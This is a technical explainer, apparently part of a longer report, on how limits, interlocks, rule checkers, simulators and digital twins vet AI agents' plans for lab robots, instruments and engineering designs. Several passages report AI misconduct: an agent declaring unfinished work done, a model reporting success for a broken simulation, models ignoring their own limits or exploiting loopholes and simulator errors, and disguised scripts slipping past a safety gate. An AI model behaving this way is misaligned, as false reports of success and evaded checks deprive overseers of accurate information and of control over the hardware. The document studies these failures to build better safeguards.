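|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of these four on rules and plans but was far behind GPT-5.5 when the robot had to act. GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule in about a quarter of the runs in which it reached the goal, compared with nearly three quarters for DeepSeek-V3.1.

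The last two columns are not directly comparable, because Zhan and colleagues tested the plans and the actions in different simulators with different sets of tasks. Still, a safe plan can lead to an unsafe action because the agent has to choose details that the plan leaves out. "Put the phone on the counter" may break no rule, but the agent may choose a spot next to water. Some agents supplied coordinates that sent the robot along an unsafe path, and the robot's basic control software usually could not stop it partway.

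The strongest models in this study date from spring 2026 and the other two in the table from 2025, so newer models may well do better. A model can also get a high safety score by doing very little. Gemma 3 27B, a small model that can process images, avoided violations in 77.3% of its runs, a higher share than GPT-5.5, but it reached the goal in only 30.5%.

Zhan and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 up to three rounds of feedback to improve its results. The share of runs that were both safe and successful rose by 8.5 percentage points when another copy of the model judged the runs, and by 14.6 points when the logical checker supplied the exact violation. The model judge had correctly classified 95% of the safe runs, but for nearly 83% of the unsafe runs it either missed the danger or identified the wrong part as the cause.

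### Harm outside the tests

Apart from cases involving self-driving cars, there appears to be no public report of a language-model agent's plan causing an injury or wrecking an instrument in 2025 or 2026. Public accounts of robot accidents seldom give enough detail to rule out such a cause. For example, in a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid-robot company Figure AI, alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. The company disputes his claims. Even if his account is accurate, the fault could have been in the motors, the control software or the AI model.

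Accident records would also miss most of the failures in this section. The foam in the well and the night of waiting injured nobody, and the physicist who tested the laser diode reported no injury. We know about these cases because the people involved chose to publish them.

### Four ways a plan can fail

An agent may propose an action that the equipment cannot perform. This has become much less common, at least in simulated homes. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote plans that could reach the goal in 16.5% of cases, compared with 90.2% for GPT-5.5. But real equipment does not always report that a command is impossible. In one laser test, Claude set the power supply to 3 volts, too little to drive the diode properly. It then raised the current setting to as high as 140 mA, and the supply accepted the settings without delivering the current. Checking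 the actual current against the requested current could have revealed the problem early.

Other actions are possible but dangerous. Zhan and colleagues asked an agent to heat vegetables in a microwave that already had a metal object inside. One plan started heating without removing the metal, which the robot could easily do. Three rounds of feedback from the model judge did not correct this. With the logical checker's feedback, the agent removed the metal first in its second round. The researchers also ran a safe and an unsafe plan on a real robot arm, with an aluminium can in the microwave, and the unsafe plan again broke the rule against heating with metal inside.

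A plan can also be based on a mistaken view of the scene. Sun and colleagues found that models' attention, a rough measure of which parts of an image influence the output, fell mainly on solid, high-contrast objects and largely missed transparent glassware. Sharper images improved recognition of the glassware, and close-up views from wrist cameras helped with hazards in general. If a checker relies on the same blurred image as the agent, both may miss a beaker, and the checker may approve a movement that would hit it.

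Finally, the agent may respond to the wrong fault, as Claude did with the bubbles. Such a response may pass every other check, because it can be possible, harmless in other circumstances and based on an accurate picture of the scene. People make this kind of mistake too. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that when Tetsuwan measured 9,143 pipette dispenses to study the precision of its equipment, about a third of the variation turned out to come from evaporation at the edge of the plate.

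A good diagnosis requires a measurement that can distinguish between the possible causes. In one of the laser tests, Claude read back the actual current, noticed that it didn't match the setting and correctly raised the voltage. But it changed the voltage partway through the series and didn't let the readings settle, which produced an erratic curve. It then attributed the curve to the diode overheating.

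## Fixed limits, interlocks and rule checks

The simplest checkers compare a proposal with numbers and rules set in advance. In the laser-diode experiment, a current limit of 11 milliamps (mA) on the power supply would have blocked Claude's first step of 50 mA, whatever the protocol recommended. The comparison takes almost no computing and gives the same answer every time. Anyone who reads the log can work out why the checker blocked a command.

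But someone has to know where to put the limit. Claude was supposed to find the current at which the diode began to lase, about 12 mA, so a current limit set near that value would have given away the answer. A 0.5 mW limit on the light would not have, but a light meter can detect too much light only after the current has produced it.

Rules can also cover combinations. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) gives examples from automated chemistry, such as the capacity of each container, the clearance around moving parts, the maximum stirring speed and a table of chemicals that must not be mixed. Such a table would stop a robot from adding hydrochloric acid to bleach. The checker only looks up the pair, so it doesn't need a model of the reaction.

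### Prompts, firmware and doors

A limit written only in a prompt is not fixed, because the model may misread or ignore it, as Claude did with its own laser protocols. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which concerns large shared laboratories, recommends treating an agent as a fallible operator. It recommends enforcing limits on travel, speed and exposure in the instrument's firmware (the software built into the device) or in the control software that all users share. If neither is possible, it recommends at least putting the limits in ordinary code that the model's output must pass through.

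A limit works best close to the hardware because agents are rarely the only users of an instrument. If the check is in the agent's tools, a colleague's old script can still drive the same motor past the limit. The paper describes a similar gap in a lock that controls who may change an instrument's settings. Programs that connect directly to the control system bypass the lock unless the control system or firmware enforces it too.

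The strictest limit is read-only access. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes a safe mode in which the agent can read instruments and data but change nothing. A less restrictive "unsafe mode" also lets the agent run code, but a person has to approve each operation in a dialog box. Requiring these approvals makes it hard to run experiments overnight.

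An interlock often tests a stand-in for the condition that matters. A door switch, for example, detects only that the door is closed, which people usually take to mean that nobody is inside. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a February 2019 accident in which a worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door. The robotic arm inside then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. The entry does not explain why the arm moved.

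### A gate for trapped ions, step by step

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, describe the trapped-ion gate from the first section in detail. Their laboratory at Duke University holds charged particles in an electric field and controls them with lasers. An experiment is a Python script that sets frequencies, voltages and switches with nanosecond timing. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes new scripts and doesn't just choose from a library, so nobody can approve them all in advance. The gate therefore examines what each script would do to the devices:

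1. The agent submits its script to the gate, which is the only program it can contact.
2. The gate scans the text for forbidden constructs, such as commands that would start other programs on the laboratory's computer.
3. If the scan finds none, the gate runs the script on a separate computer, with software models in place of the real devices. This produces a line-by-line list of every hardware operation the script would perform.
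4. The gate compares each operation with the limits that the operator has set for that particular device, for example the highest voltage on one output. A single value outside its limits blocks the script.
5. If every value is within its limits, the gate issues a token that works once and only for that exact content. If the agent then changes a single number in the script, it needs a new token.

Wang and colleagues write that when a script uses a device with no limits on file, the gate blocks it and refers it to a person, who can add limits or approve that one call. They say the same happens if the simulator is unavailable. But their later table of the gate's boundaries lists undeclared devices among the things that pass. Until that is cleared up, it is safest to assume that the gate protects only declared devices.

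Some actions always need a person's approval, such as turning off the field that traps the ions, which loses all of them and means reloading the trap. The gate rejects any script that operates the valve for letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms, so it cannot operate it.

The gate approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set. Wang and colleagues attribute the absence of false rejects to the design, which bases each verdict on fixed limits and a simulated run, without a language model. This design explains why the verdicts are consistent, but their correctness also depends on well-chosen limits. If the operator had set a limit too low, the gate would have consistently rejected good scripts.

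The team tested its gate with scripts written to evade it. The gate stopped every undisguised command that exceeded a set limit, but some disguised code got through.

### What the gate leaves unchecked

In some experiments, a measurement determines the next step. Suppose a script counts the photons coming from an ion and raises a voltage if it counts more than ten. In the simulation, the photon counter always returns zero, so the list of operations doesn't include the higher voltage and the gate can't check it against the limit. The text scan therefore rejects scripts that visibly branch on a measurement, although it can miss some that branch indirectly.

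Simulating every branch would solve the problem only for short scripts. Each yes-or-no measurement can double the number of possible paths, so 10 measurements give 1,024 paths and 30 give more than a billion. If the script repeats a step until a measurement comes out right, the number of paths has no fixed limit. The calibrations in the study were unaffected because they fixed every operation before taking any measurement. But the gate cannot fully check experiments that have to react to measurements within a fraction of a second.

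A set of limits can also be incomplete even if every number in it is correct. Suppose three channels feed the same laser beam, each may contribute up to 40 milliwatts, and the beam has to stay below 100 milliwatts. If all three run at 40, each passes its individual check, but the beam reaches 120. Wang and colleagues leave it to the operator to write a separate limit for the total.

The gate also doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense. In one project, the agent tried to cancel magnetic noise from the mains electricity by sending an opposing signal to a coil. It kept adjusting the strength and timing of the whole signal, although each frequency needed its own correction. Several times it declared the job finished too early, and an operator had to redirect it. No limit on voltage or frequency would have exposed the mistake, because a useless signal can be harmless to the equipment.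 The same model answered the separate physics questions correctly when the researchers later asked them in a fresh conversation.

### Rules from a chemistry laboratory's own commands

In a chemistry laboratory, much of the danger comes from how devices interact. A hotplate's firmware can cap its temperature, but it has no information about the arm reaching for the vial on top. At the Hein Lab, a self-driving chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, the glass door of a powder-dosing device broke because a programmer left out the command to open it.

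In *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (2024), Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues describe a checker for mistakes of this kind. They built it for human programmers, but it intercepts commands as a script runs, so it would work the same way on an agent's script.

The team started with three months of commands recorded at the Hein Lab and looked for patterns, such as the door opening before the arm goes in. They also took checks from the lab's existing scripts and asked its researchers what worried them. This produced eleven general rules and four specific to the lab. One of the four allows liquid into a container only if it already holds a solid, which may be sensible there but would block safe experiments elsewhere. A command log records what people did but not why, and when the log conflicted with the researchers' safety criteria, the team followed the criteria.

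RABIT stores the rules as conditions that must hold before an action and changes that should follow it. For example, the door of the dosing device must be open before the arm may enter. After the arm enters, RABIT records it as inside, so a command to close the door fails its condition. RABIT also reads the devices' actual state after each action and stops the experiment if it differs from the expected state. These checks add about 0.03 seconds of delay. An optional simulator that checks the arm's path for collisions raises the delay to about 2 seconds, mostly because of its graphics.

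To test RABIT, a collaborator acted as an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially harmful changes to scripts, which then ran on cheap robot arms among cardboard and toy equipment. RABIT caught 8 of them. After the team modified it, it caught 12, including all 6 errors that could have broken expensive equipment but only 1 of the 3 that would have wasted chemicals. Adding the simulator brought the total to 13. RABIT raised no false alarms.

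The first score, 50%, is the best guide to how RABIT would handle unfamiliar mistakes, since the team had already seen the errors when it made its changes. Even that comes from one person's 16 ideas, and Wattoo and colleagues warn against reading the results as a detection rate for real laboratories. The reasons for the misses are more informative:

| Error | Why RABIT missed it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
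| Two arms collide | Each arm has its own coordinates, and converting them gave errors of about 3 cm | Move one arm at a time, or put a virtual wall between them |
| The arm carries on without a vial | The gripper has no sensor | Add a pressure sensor or camera |
| A vial in the gripper hits the platform | RABIT used the dimensions of the empty arm | Add the vial's dimensions |
| The arm skips a position it cannot reach | The arm reported no error | Simulate the path it takes instead |

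In most of these cases, RABIT lacked the information to apply even a better rule. For example, a rule that the gripper must be holding a vial is easy to write, but RABIT can't enforce it if no instrument can detect the vial.

The absence of false alarms matters because people learn to ignore alarms that are often false, as they did with the Therac-25. Another laboratory at the same university told the team that it had stopped using its safety sensors because they might give false alarms or malfunction.

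Designers must also decide what a machine should do after a check fails. RABIT stops the experiment, as the Hein Lab recommended, but Wattoo and colleagues point out that this could leave an arm holding a volatile chemical where someone may bump into it. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that engineers should define in advance the state a robot must reach when it loses its authorization to continue. For the arm, that could mean putting the vial down before stopping.

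### Device descriptions and six faults

Rules like RABIT's depend on a description of the equipment. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours entering the details for one, and the RABIT team spent another four finding the mistakes, including a minus sign that should have been a plus.

The Model Hardware Standard puts a description of a device, including its safety limits, into the driver, the software that connects the device to a computer. The driver's basic commands are simple, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". Anthropic explains that users add facts about the device in ordinary language, or let an agent interview them about it. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

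A limit that the driver enforces is a check, because it still holds when the agent has forgotten it. Information given to the agent, such as the weight of a robot arm, is advice and helps only if the agent takes it into account.

According to noze, the only published test of these protections took place at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, which ran on three computers with incompatible software. They created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. The same equipment also completed dose-response experiments, so the system wasn't simply blocking everything.

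Six is a small sample. A checker that misses a quarter of all faults would still catch all six about 18% of the time (0.75^6) if the faults were a random selection, which they were not. All six are also conditions that a device or camera can report before the run begins, whereas the foam in Genentech's well appeared during the work and needed a diagnosis. The test is good evidence that the system can refuse to start when something is obviously wrong, but little evidence of how it handles trouble that develops later.

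It is also little evidence of how good the limits are in other laboratories. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a common driver cannot determine accurate limits or guarantee that the descriptions are complete. If a user enters a maximum of 200 °C for a hotplate that should stay below 120 °C, the driver will enforce 200 °C. In late August, noze found that Anthropic had not yet published the specification, so outsiders could not examine the standard.

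### Fewer commands, fewer possible mistakes

Designers can also prevent bad commands by restricting which commands the model can write. Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, built a kitchen robot whose language model, Claude Sonnet 4, can only call a few named skills, such as picking up an object or pouring from one container into another. The model cannot supply coordinates or joint angles.

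Each call has to pass three tests. It must contain the right fields with the right types of value, its numbers must be in range, and any object it names must be one that the camera has found. Suppose the camera has found cup A and cup B, and the maximum tilt is 120 degrees:

| Call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Pour into cup B, tilt 90 degrees, 3 seconds | Passes |
| Pour into cup B, tilt "a little", 3 seconds | Rejected, because the tilt is not a number |
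| Pour into cup B, tilt 400 degrees, 3 seconds | Rejected, because the tilt is out of range |
| Pour into cup C, tilt 90 degrees, 3 seconds | Rejected, because there is no cup C |

Conventional robot software works out a path and tests it for reach and collisions only after this. This process prevents whole classes of error, including invented functions, impossible joint angles and imaginary cups. However, a valid command may still not be what the user wanted. For example, the first call in the table passes even if the user wanted the water in cup A.

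The robot succeeded in 72.5% of 40 pouring trials, compared with 50% for a hand-written sequence of the same movements. These results don't show how much the three tests helped, because Hong and colleagues kept the tests in every version that used the language model. The argument for restricted commands is mainly logical, since they prevent the model from specifying any joint angle, including a bad one.

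In the experiments, rejection worked much better when the system could try again. Without retries, the success rate fell to 25%. Many failures arose when the software could not find a workable path, and it often found one on another attempt. Retrying at that stage takes little effort because nothing has moved yet.

In another task, the robot put a piece of fruit in a bowl in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, the camera system gave the wrong position for an object near the edge of its view, and the arm collided with something as it reached for the fruit. The path had passed the collision check, which relied on that wrong position.

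An agent restricted to a fixed set of commands can do only what somebody has prepared. In *PUDA* (2026), a system for automated laboratories, the agent combines named commands into a protocol, but during an experiment it cannot rewrite the reviewed code that operates each device. Wang and colleagues wanted their agent to invent new pulse sequences, so they let it write code freely and had to build much more elaborate checks. For a laboratory that repeats a few dozen operations, a short list of commands is probably better.

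### Repair instead of rejection

A checker can also correct a proposal without sending it back. Schroder, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, describe a system in which a person types a task for a two-armed robot, such as clearing a table, and GPT-5.1 writes the plan. The system then makes three checks, each with its own repair:

- If the plan closes the gripper too far from the object, SHRIMP replaces the position with the one the camera measured.
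- If the two hands would come too close together, it adds a movement that pulls an arm back.
- If an arm, or something it is carrying, would hit another object on the way, it raises the path.

Repairing a faulty plan automatically saves another round with the model, which might return a plan with a different fault. It works well when there is one obvious correction. If the plan says to grasp the red cup and the gripper is 10 cm to the left of it, moving the gripper to the cup is almost certainly right. But if the model meant the blue cup and wrote "red" by mistake, the robot will grasp the wrong cup. Rejecting the plan might have revealed the mistake.

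SHRIMP reduces this risk by showing the plan in a simulation before the real robot moves. Schroder and colleagues tested the system with 35 people, who felt more in control when they could see and edit every step than when they could see none. The study was about the interface, so it does not report how often the automatic repairs were correct.

PhysKit, a set of tools for AI agents in experimental physics, takes the opposite approach to missing information. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) explains that PhysKit's gate rejects any experiment that leaves out a required setting and does not fill in a default. Repair is reasonable when the correct value is a fact about the world, such as a cup's position, which a camera can measure. It is much riskier when the value depends on what somebody intended, because no instrument can measure how long the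 agent meant a laser pulse to last.

### Who writes the rules, and how they go out of date

In the systems described here, the limits come from equipment operators, laboratory staff, logs of past commands and sometimes the agent itself. With PhysKit, the user and the agent agree on the allowed range of every setting before the experiments begin. They set the safety limits at levels the equipment can sustain, below its absolute maximum. An agent can help set limits by reading a long manual, but if it misreads the manual, the limit and the later command may contain the same mistake. A person should therefore check the limits against the manufacturer's figures.

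A correct rule can also give the wrong result if the record of what is in the machine is wrong. A checker with a rule against mixing two chemicals may still approve the mixture if someone has put a vial in the wrong slot. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an automated laboratory where a technician confirms the layout by editing the arrangement the agent requested until it matches the vials that are physically there. Nobody can do this step remotely, and the system won't accept the setup as ready until every vial has a position.

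Rules also go out of date. A laboratory may fit a longer gripper, move a hotplate or install a stronger laser, and commands that are no longer safe will still pass the old limits. Someone can also change a rule for a good reason without noticing who depends on it. In May 2019, a worker was labelling pallets in an area that a driverless warehouse vehicle's software had previously excluded. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* reports that somebody had changed the area's setting to "free". The vehicle put down a pallet of tiles there and pinned her against another pallet. A coworker pressed an emergency stop button on the vehicle, but the button failed. No AI agent was involved, and the vehicle's route was presumably valid under the new setting.

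Even if a new rule is correct, scripts approved under the old one can still run. To save time, the trapped-ion gate keeps a record of scripts that have passed and does not simulate an identical script again. If an operator lowers a voltage limit from 10 to 8 volts because a part has aged, a 9-volt script that passed last week can still run. Wang and colleagues chose not to recheck every stored script automatically because this would take too long during routine tuning, so the operator has to remember to cancel the old approvals by hand.

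## Simulators and engineering solvers as checkers

A simulator calculates an arm's whole movement, so it can show whether the arm will hit a centrifuge halfway through a turn. A fixed limit can block an arm that moves too fast, but it cannot predict that collision. The programs in this section predict what commands would do, or how a part would behave under load. The trapped-ion gate also runs its scripts in simulation, but only to list the commands they would send.

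### How a simulator moves a scene forward

Most robot simulators treat objects as rigid bodies, which never bend. The program stores each body's shape, mass, position and velocity, and moves the scene forward in short steps, often of about a millisecond. In each step, it does the following:

- It adds up the forces on each body, such as gravity and the push of the motors.
- It divides the force by the body's mass to find the acceleration, and updates the velocity.
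- It moves the body by its velocity times the length of the step.
- It looks for bodies that touch or overlap. To save time, it first compares simple boxes around them, and compares the exact shapes only where the boxes overlap.
- It calculates the forces that keep touching bodies apart and the friction between them.

A checker can reject a plan as soon as the simulator finds a contact that should not happen. But the simulator usually looks for contacts only once per time step, so it can miss one. Suppose a steel ball 4 mm across flies at 2 metres per second towards a metal sheet 1 mm thick. With steps of 10 milliseconds, the ball moves 20 mm between checks but overlaps the sheet for only 5 mm, so about three times out of four the simulator misses the contact and the ball passes straight through. With steps of 1 millisecond, the ball moves only 2 mm between checks and the simulator cannot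 miss the contact, but the simulation needs ten times as many steps. Some simulators can instead check the whole path between two steps.

### A plan with its numbers left open

A language model may be able to plan a drawing of a five-pointed star but not determine whether a robot arm can reach all the points. *Trust the PRoC3S* (2024), by Aidan Curtis, Nishanth Kumar and colleagues at MIT, therefore uses a simulation to check the model's plan. The model writes the plan as a program but leaves some numbers open, such as the star's position and size. The system then tries different values in a simulation of the robot's surroundings. If one set of values lets the arm finish without hitting an obstacle or exceeding its reach, the robot uses it. If none works, the model writes a new plan.

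This lets the system handle many rejections without going back to the language model. For example, if a star is too big for the arm, the system can try a smaller one.

MIT EECS's *Teaching a robot its limits, to complete open-ended tasks safely* reports that PRoC3S succeeded in 8 of 10 simulated trials each for drawing stars and letters, and was more consistent than two comparable methods. On a real arm, it lined up blocks and sorted coloured ones into matching bowls. Ten trials per task is a small sample, and the simulated trials provide little evidence about modelling error because both the check and the test used simulation.

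### A scene built from what the robot sees

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes a system that builds the simulated room automatically. The robot first scans the room and makes a map with a description, pictures and measured surface points for each object. PerceptTwin then finds a similar object in a library of 3D models, or generates one from the pictures, and puts it in the measured position. It uses a language model to determine what the robot can do with each object, such as open it or slice it. A scene with about 30 objects took about 5 minutes to build with the library and about an hour with generated models.

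The system then runs the plan in this scene. Each action has preconditions. For example, the robot can open a fridge only if it is nearby and its hand is free, so a one-armed robot holding a mug cannot open the fridge to put the mug inside. A second language model, called the judge, then compares descriptions of the scene from before and after the run and reports anything wrong or unsafe.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this on five tasks with toy blocks and vegetables, with five runs each. GPT-5's plans succeeded in 24% of runs at first and in 88% after up to five rounds of feedback. The success rate rose from 8% to 48% for the smaller GPT-5 Mini, and from 0% to 12% for GPT-5 Nano.

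This simulation involves less physics than the word suggests. Slicing a pepper changes only a line of text in the scene's description, and the feedback comes from the preconditions and the judge. Gauthier and colleagues reviewed the judge's final answers by hand and found them mostly right. In one task, though, the judge twice rejected a tower of blocks for not standing inside a box, although nobody had asked for the tower to be there.

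The check also relies heavily on the map. To test a harmful request, the researchers put a plastic toy in the scene and changed its label to "bomb", and the judge flagged the plans to set it off. A real hazard that the map labels as a toy would therefore probably pass the check.

### A laboratory's digital twin

A digital twin is a simulated copy of particular equipment or a particular place. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) built one for automated laboratories at Argonne National Laboratory. They started with 3D models of the robots, added joints and collision shapes, and arranged the models to match the real room. The usual control software then sends its commands to the simulated robots instead of the real ones.

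The twin ignores intended contacts, such as a gripper closing on a plate, and stops the run if anything else collides. It also checks whether a plate is present when the arm tries to pick it up, and whether the arm can reach the requested position. The language model that wrote the protocol receives a plain-English description of the problem and tries again.

The main test was a PCR run, which copies DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. The reference protocol had 18 commands for a liquid handler, an arm, a machine that seals the plate, another that peels off the seal, a heating device and a plate reader. GPT-5 made no mistakes. The other five models left out commands to open the heating device and the plate reader, so the arm would have pushed the plate against a closed lid. They needed two or three simulated runs to pass. After one error message, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected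 every closed lid, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the one named in the message. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes.

In one test, Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan and had it review its own protocol without the twin. It noticed that two plates would end up in the same place and fixed this, then declared the protocol ready. But some plates were still turned the wrong way for the transfer, and the lids were still closed. A fixed rule like RABIT's could have caught the closed lids with much less computing than the twin, which is more useful for collisions that nobody has written a rule for.

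The twin's main limit is that it can pass a faulty protocol. The protocol from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed every simulated check, but a person noticed that it left out the step of peeling the seal off the plate, which is necessary for the plate reader to measure correctly. The twin also does not simulate liquids or chemical reactions, so it could not have predicted the foam in Genentech's well. Because of these limits, a researcher reviews each protocol after it passes. The team ran one PCR protocol on the real equipment, and the results matched those of a scientist working by hand.

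### Two drives on Mars

Checking a plan in advance is especially important when nobody can intervene. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so engineers send the Perseverance rover a complete route and see the result later. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes that Claude planned, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover.

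Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, then built each route from ten-metre segments. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through the rover's digital twin and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL describes this as a test of whether the commands were compatible with the rover's software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards.

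The only specific correction on record came from the engineers, who adjusted the route through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. They could see the ripples more clearly because they had images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen. Sand is a serious danger to rovers. Spirit got stuck in it in 2009 and never moved again. Neither organisation mentions any error that the simulation caught, so the drives are good evidence that a checked plan can work, but only weakly indicate how much the simulation contributed.

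### From a shape to a verdict

Unlike rigid-body simulation, finite element analysis can show whether a part will bend or break. The program divides the part into small pieces called elements, which meet at points called nodes and together form a mesh. It then finds how far each node has to move for all the forces to balance, and calculates the stress in each element from those movements.

A steel bar with two elements can be solved by hand. One end is fixed to a wall, and a force of 10,000 N pulls the other. Each half is 100 mm long. The half next to the wall has a cross-section of 200 mm² and the other half 100 mm².

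1. **Stiffness.** An element's stiffness is the steel's elastic modulus times the cross-section, divided by the length. The thick half has 200,000 × 200 ÷ 100 = 400,000 N/mm, and the thin half has 200,000 N/mm.
2. **Movement.** Both halves carry the full 10,000 N. The thick half stretches by 10,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.025 mm and the thin half by 0.05 mm, so the free end moves 0.075 mm.
3. **Stress.** The thin half stretches by 0.05 ÷ 100 = 0.0005 of its length. Multiplying this strain by the elastic modulus gives a stress of 100 MPa. The thick half has 50 MPa.
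4. **Verdict.** With a yield strength of 250 MPa, the safety factor is 2.5. The bar passes if the requirement is 1.5.

A real mesh may have tens of thousands of elements, and the program solves all their equations together. The great advantage of a mesh is that it follows the part's shape, so a mesh of the drilled steel bracket would include the bolt hole that the formula left out.

A mesh of two elements is too coarse to show the sharp rise in stress at the inner corner of a real bar, where the thick half meets the thin one. Smaller elements can show it, but if the corner in the model is perfectly sharp, the calculated stress there keeps rising as the elements shrink. The greatest calculated stress then depends on the mesh as well as the part, so someone has to decide how to interpret it.

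### A stent with 1,650 adjustable values

A stent is a small tube of zigzag metal struts that holds a blood vessel open. Doctors expand it with a balloon, and most of the strain falls on the bends between the struts. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent to reduce that strain. The agent could change about 1,650 values, from the length of the struts to small bumps on each bend. The new stent had to be as wide inside as the original, shorten no more when expanded and use no more metal.

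A fixed program built each stent design as a solid, divided it into about 37,000 elements and simulated the expansion, which took about two hours. The score was the 90th percentile of the strains in the stent's 60 bends, so only six bends had higher strains. The team didn't use the highest strain because it depends too much on the mesh. The agent could run up to 15 simulations, including one of the original design. Its best design reduced the score by 32%, and the language model cost $19.

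They also measured how much the score varied by chance. They rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, which should make no real difference, and the scores moved by up to 0.003. The agent had lowered the score by 0.052, from 0.160 to 0.109, so chance differences between meshes cannot explain the improvement.

The team also closed some loopholes in advance. It set the limit on shortening in millimetres because the agent could have met a percentage limit with a longer stent that shortened by the same length. In early trials, two of three answers from the model did make the stent longer.

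The two-hour simulation left out crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto the balloon before use. A colleague ran one of the agent's earlier designs through a fuller model that includes crimping and damage, for a different magnesium alloy. The design was 14% better than the original in the fuller model, compared with 25% in the two-hour simulation, and its most damaged spot had 63% less damage. But it also had two drawbacks that the two-hour simulation could not show: it needed about 16% more force to crimp, and slightly more of its metal passed the point where damage begins to spread.

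The agent never set up the simulation itself. In a separate test, Starostina and colleagues asked six models to write a complete simulation of a bar under tension. Most succeeded, but in three of nine sessions the weakest, Qwen 3.5, reported success with a simulation that ran without errors and measured the wrong thing. In one of these simulations, the pulling force was zero. A bar with no force on it is never overloaded, so a checker that accepts the agent's own set-up can easily make a false accept.

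### Testing the solver and the model as well

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...*, describe a system that tries to catch this kind of error. It designs beams, trusses and frames, and it has three layers of checks:

| What could be wrong | Check |
|---|---|
| The solver | Ten standard problems with known answers, which it must match to within 1% to 3% |
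| The model of this structure | Tests that the model has nodes, supports and loads, and a drawing that the user has to confirm |
| The design | Comparison of stress, sag and slenderness with the limits in building standards |

The automatic tests in the middle row check only that the model has nodes, supports and loads, so the drawing matters. Suppose a beam rests on a support at each end, but the agent models both ends as clamped. The model would pass. Under an evenly spread load, a clamped beam sags only a fifth as much as one that rests on its supports, so the solver would calculate 10 mm of sag, with no arithmetic error, for a beam that will sag 50 mm.

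If a design breaks a standard, the agent receives feedback on which limit the design exceeded and by how much, and it has up to ten rounds to repair the design. Luo and colleagues tested this on 44 cases, with ten runs each. Feedback raised the share of designs that met the standards from 56.8% to 98.6%. The average minimum safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7, an improvement because many of the first designs were far stronger than necessary. The designs also used about 5.8% less material.

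In all six failed runs, the frame's basic layout was at fault, and the agent could not fix it by resizing the members. The system marked these designs as failed and left the decision to the engineer.

The 98.6% figure needs careful interpretation because the same checker guided the repairs and decided which designs passed. If the checker misses a type of flaw, the agent gets no feedback on it and the final score doesn't count it. Luo and colleagues compared the solver with independent calculations, which makes a numerical fault less likely, but no independent engineer has judged the finished designs.

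### Where the simulation and the world differ

Even a well-tested solver gives wrong results if its inputs are wrong, and some inputs, commonly friction, are hard to know. Suppose a gripper holds a 500 g flask by squeezing it from both sides with 10 N. The flask weighs about 4.9 N, and friction can support up to 2 × 10 N times the friction coefficient, which measures how well two surfaces grip each other. With a coefficient of 0.5, the limit is 10 N and the flask stays in place. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, the limit is 4 N and the flask slips. A simulator that uses the coefficient for dry glass would not predict the slip, so the movement would pass the check.

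Wear has a similar effect, since rubber pads grip less well as they age. Liquids are harder to simulate than solids because they splash, foam and stick to surfaces, and many robot simulators leave them out. Loads can also be unknown, since someone may hang a coat on a bracket that an engineer designed for a camera.

One response is to test a range of values. If the friction coefficient might be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, the checker can simulate the movement at several values in that range and approve it only if it succeeds at every one. The gripper would then have to squeeze with at least 12.3 N. This prevents some false accepts, but it also rejects movements that would have worked on a dry day, and 12.3 N might crack a thin flask. Testing a range also covers only the uncertainties that somebody has thought of.

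### Solar panels that floated

An agent that searches for the highest score can find the simulator's errors and exploit them in its designs. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) provides the clearest recent example.

Flat solar panels lose much of the morning and evening sun because the light strikes them at a shallow angle. A three-dimensional structure can catch more of it. Brenner and colleagues used a system in which a language model writes a program that generates a structure. A simulator traces rays of sunlight, works out which panels are in shadow and calculates the energy the structure would collect over one June day in Boston. The system keeps many versions of the program and has the model modify the promising ones.

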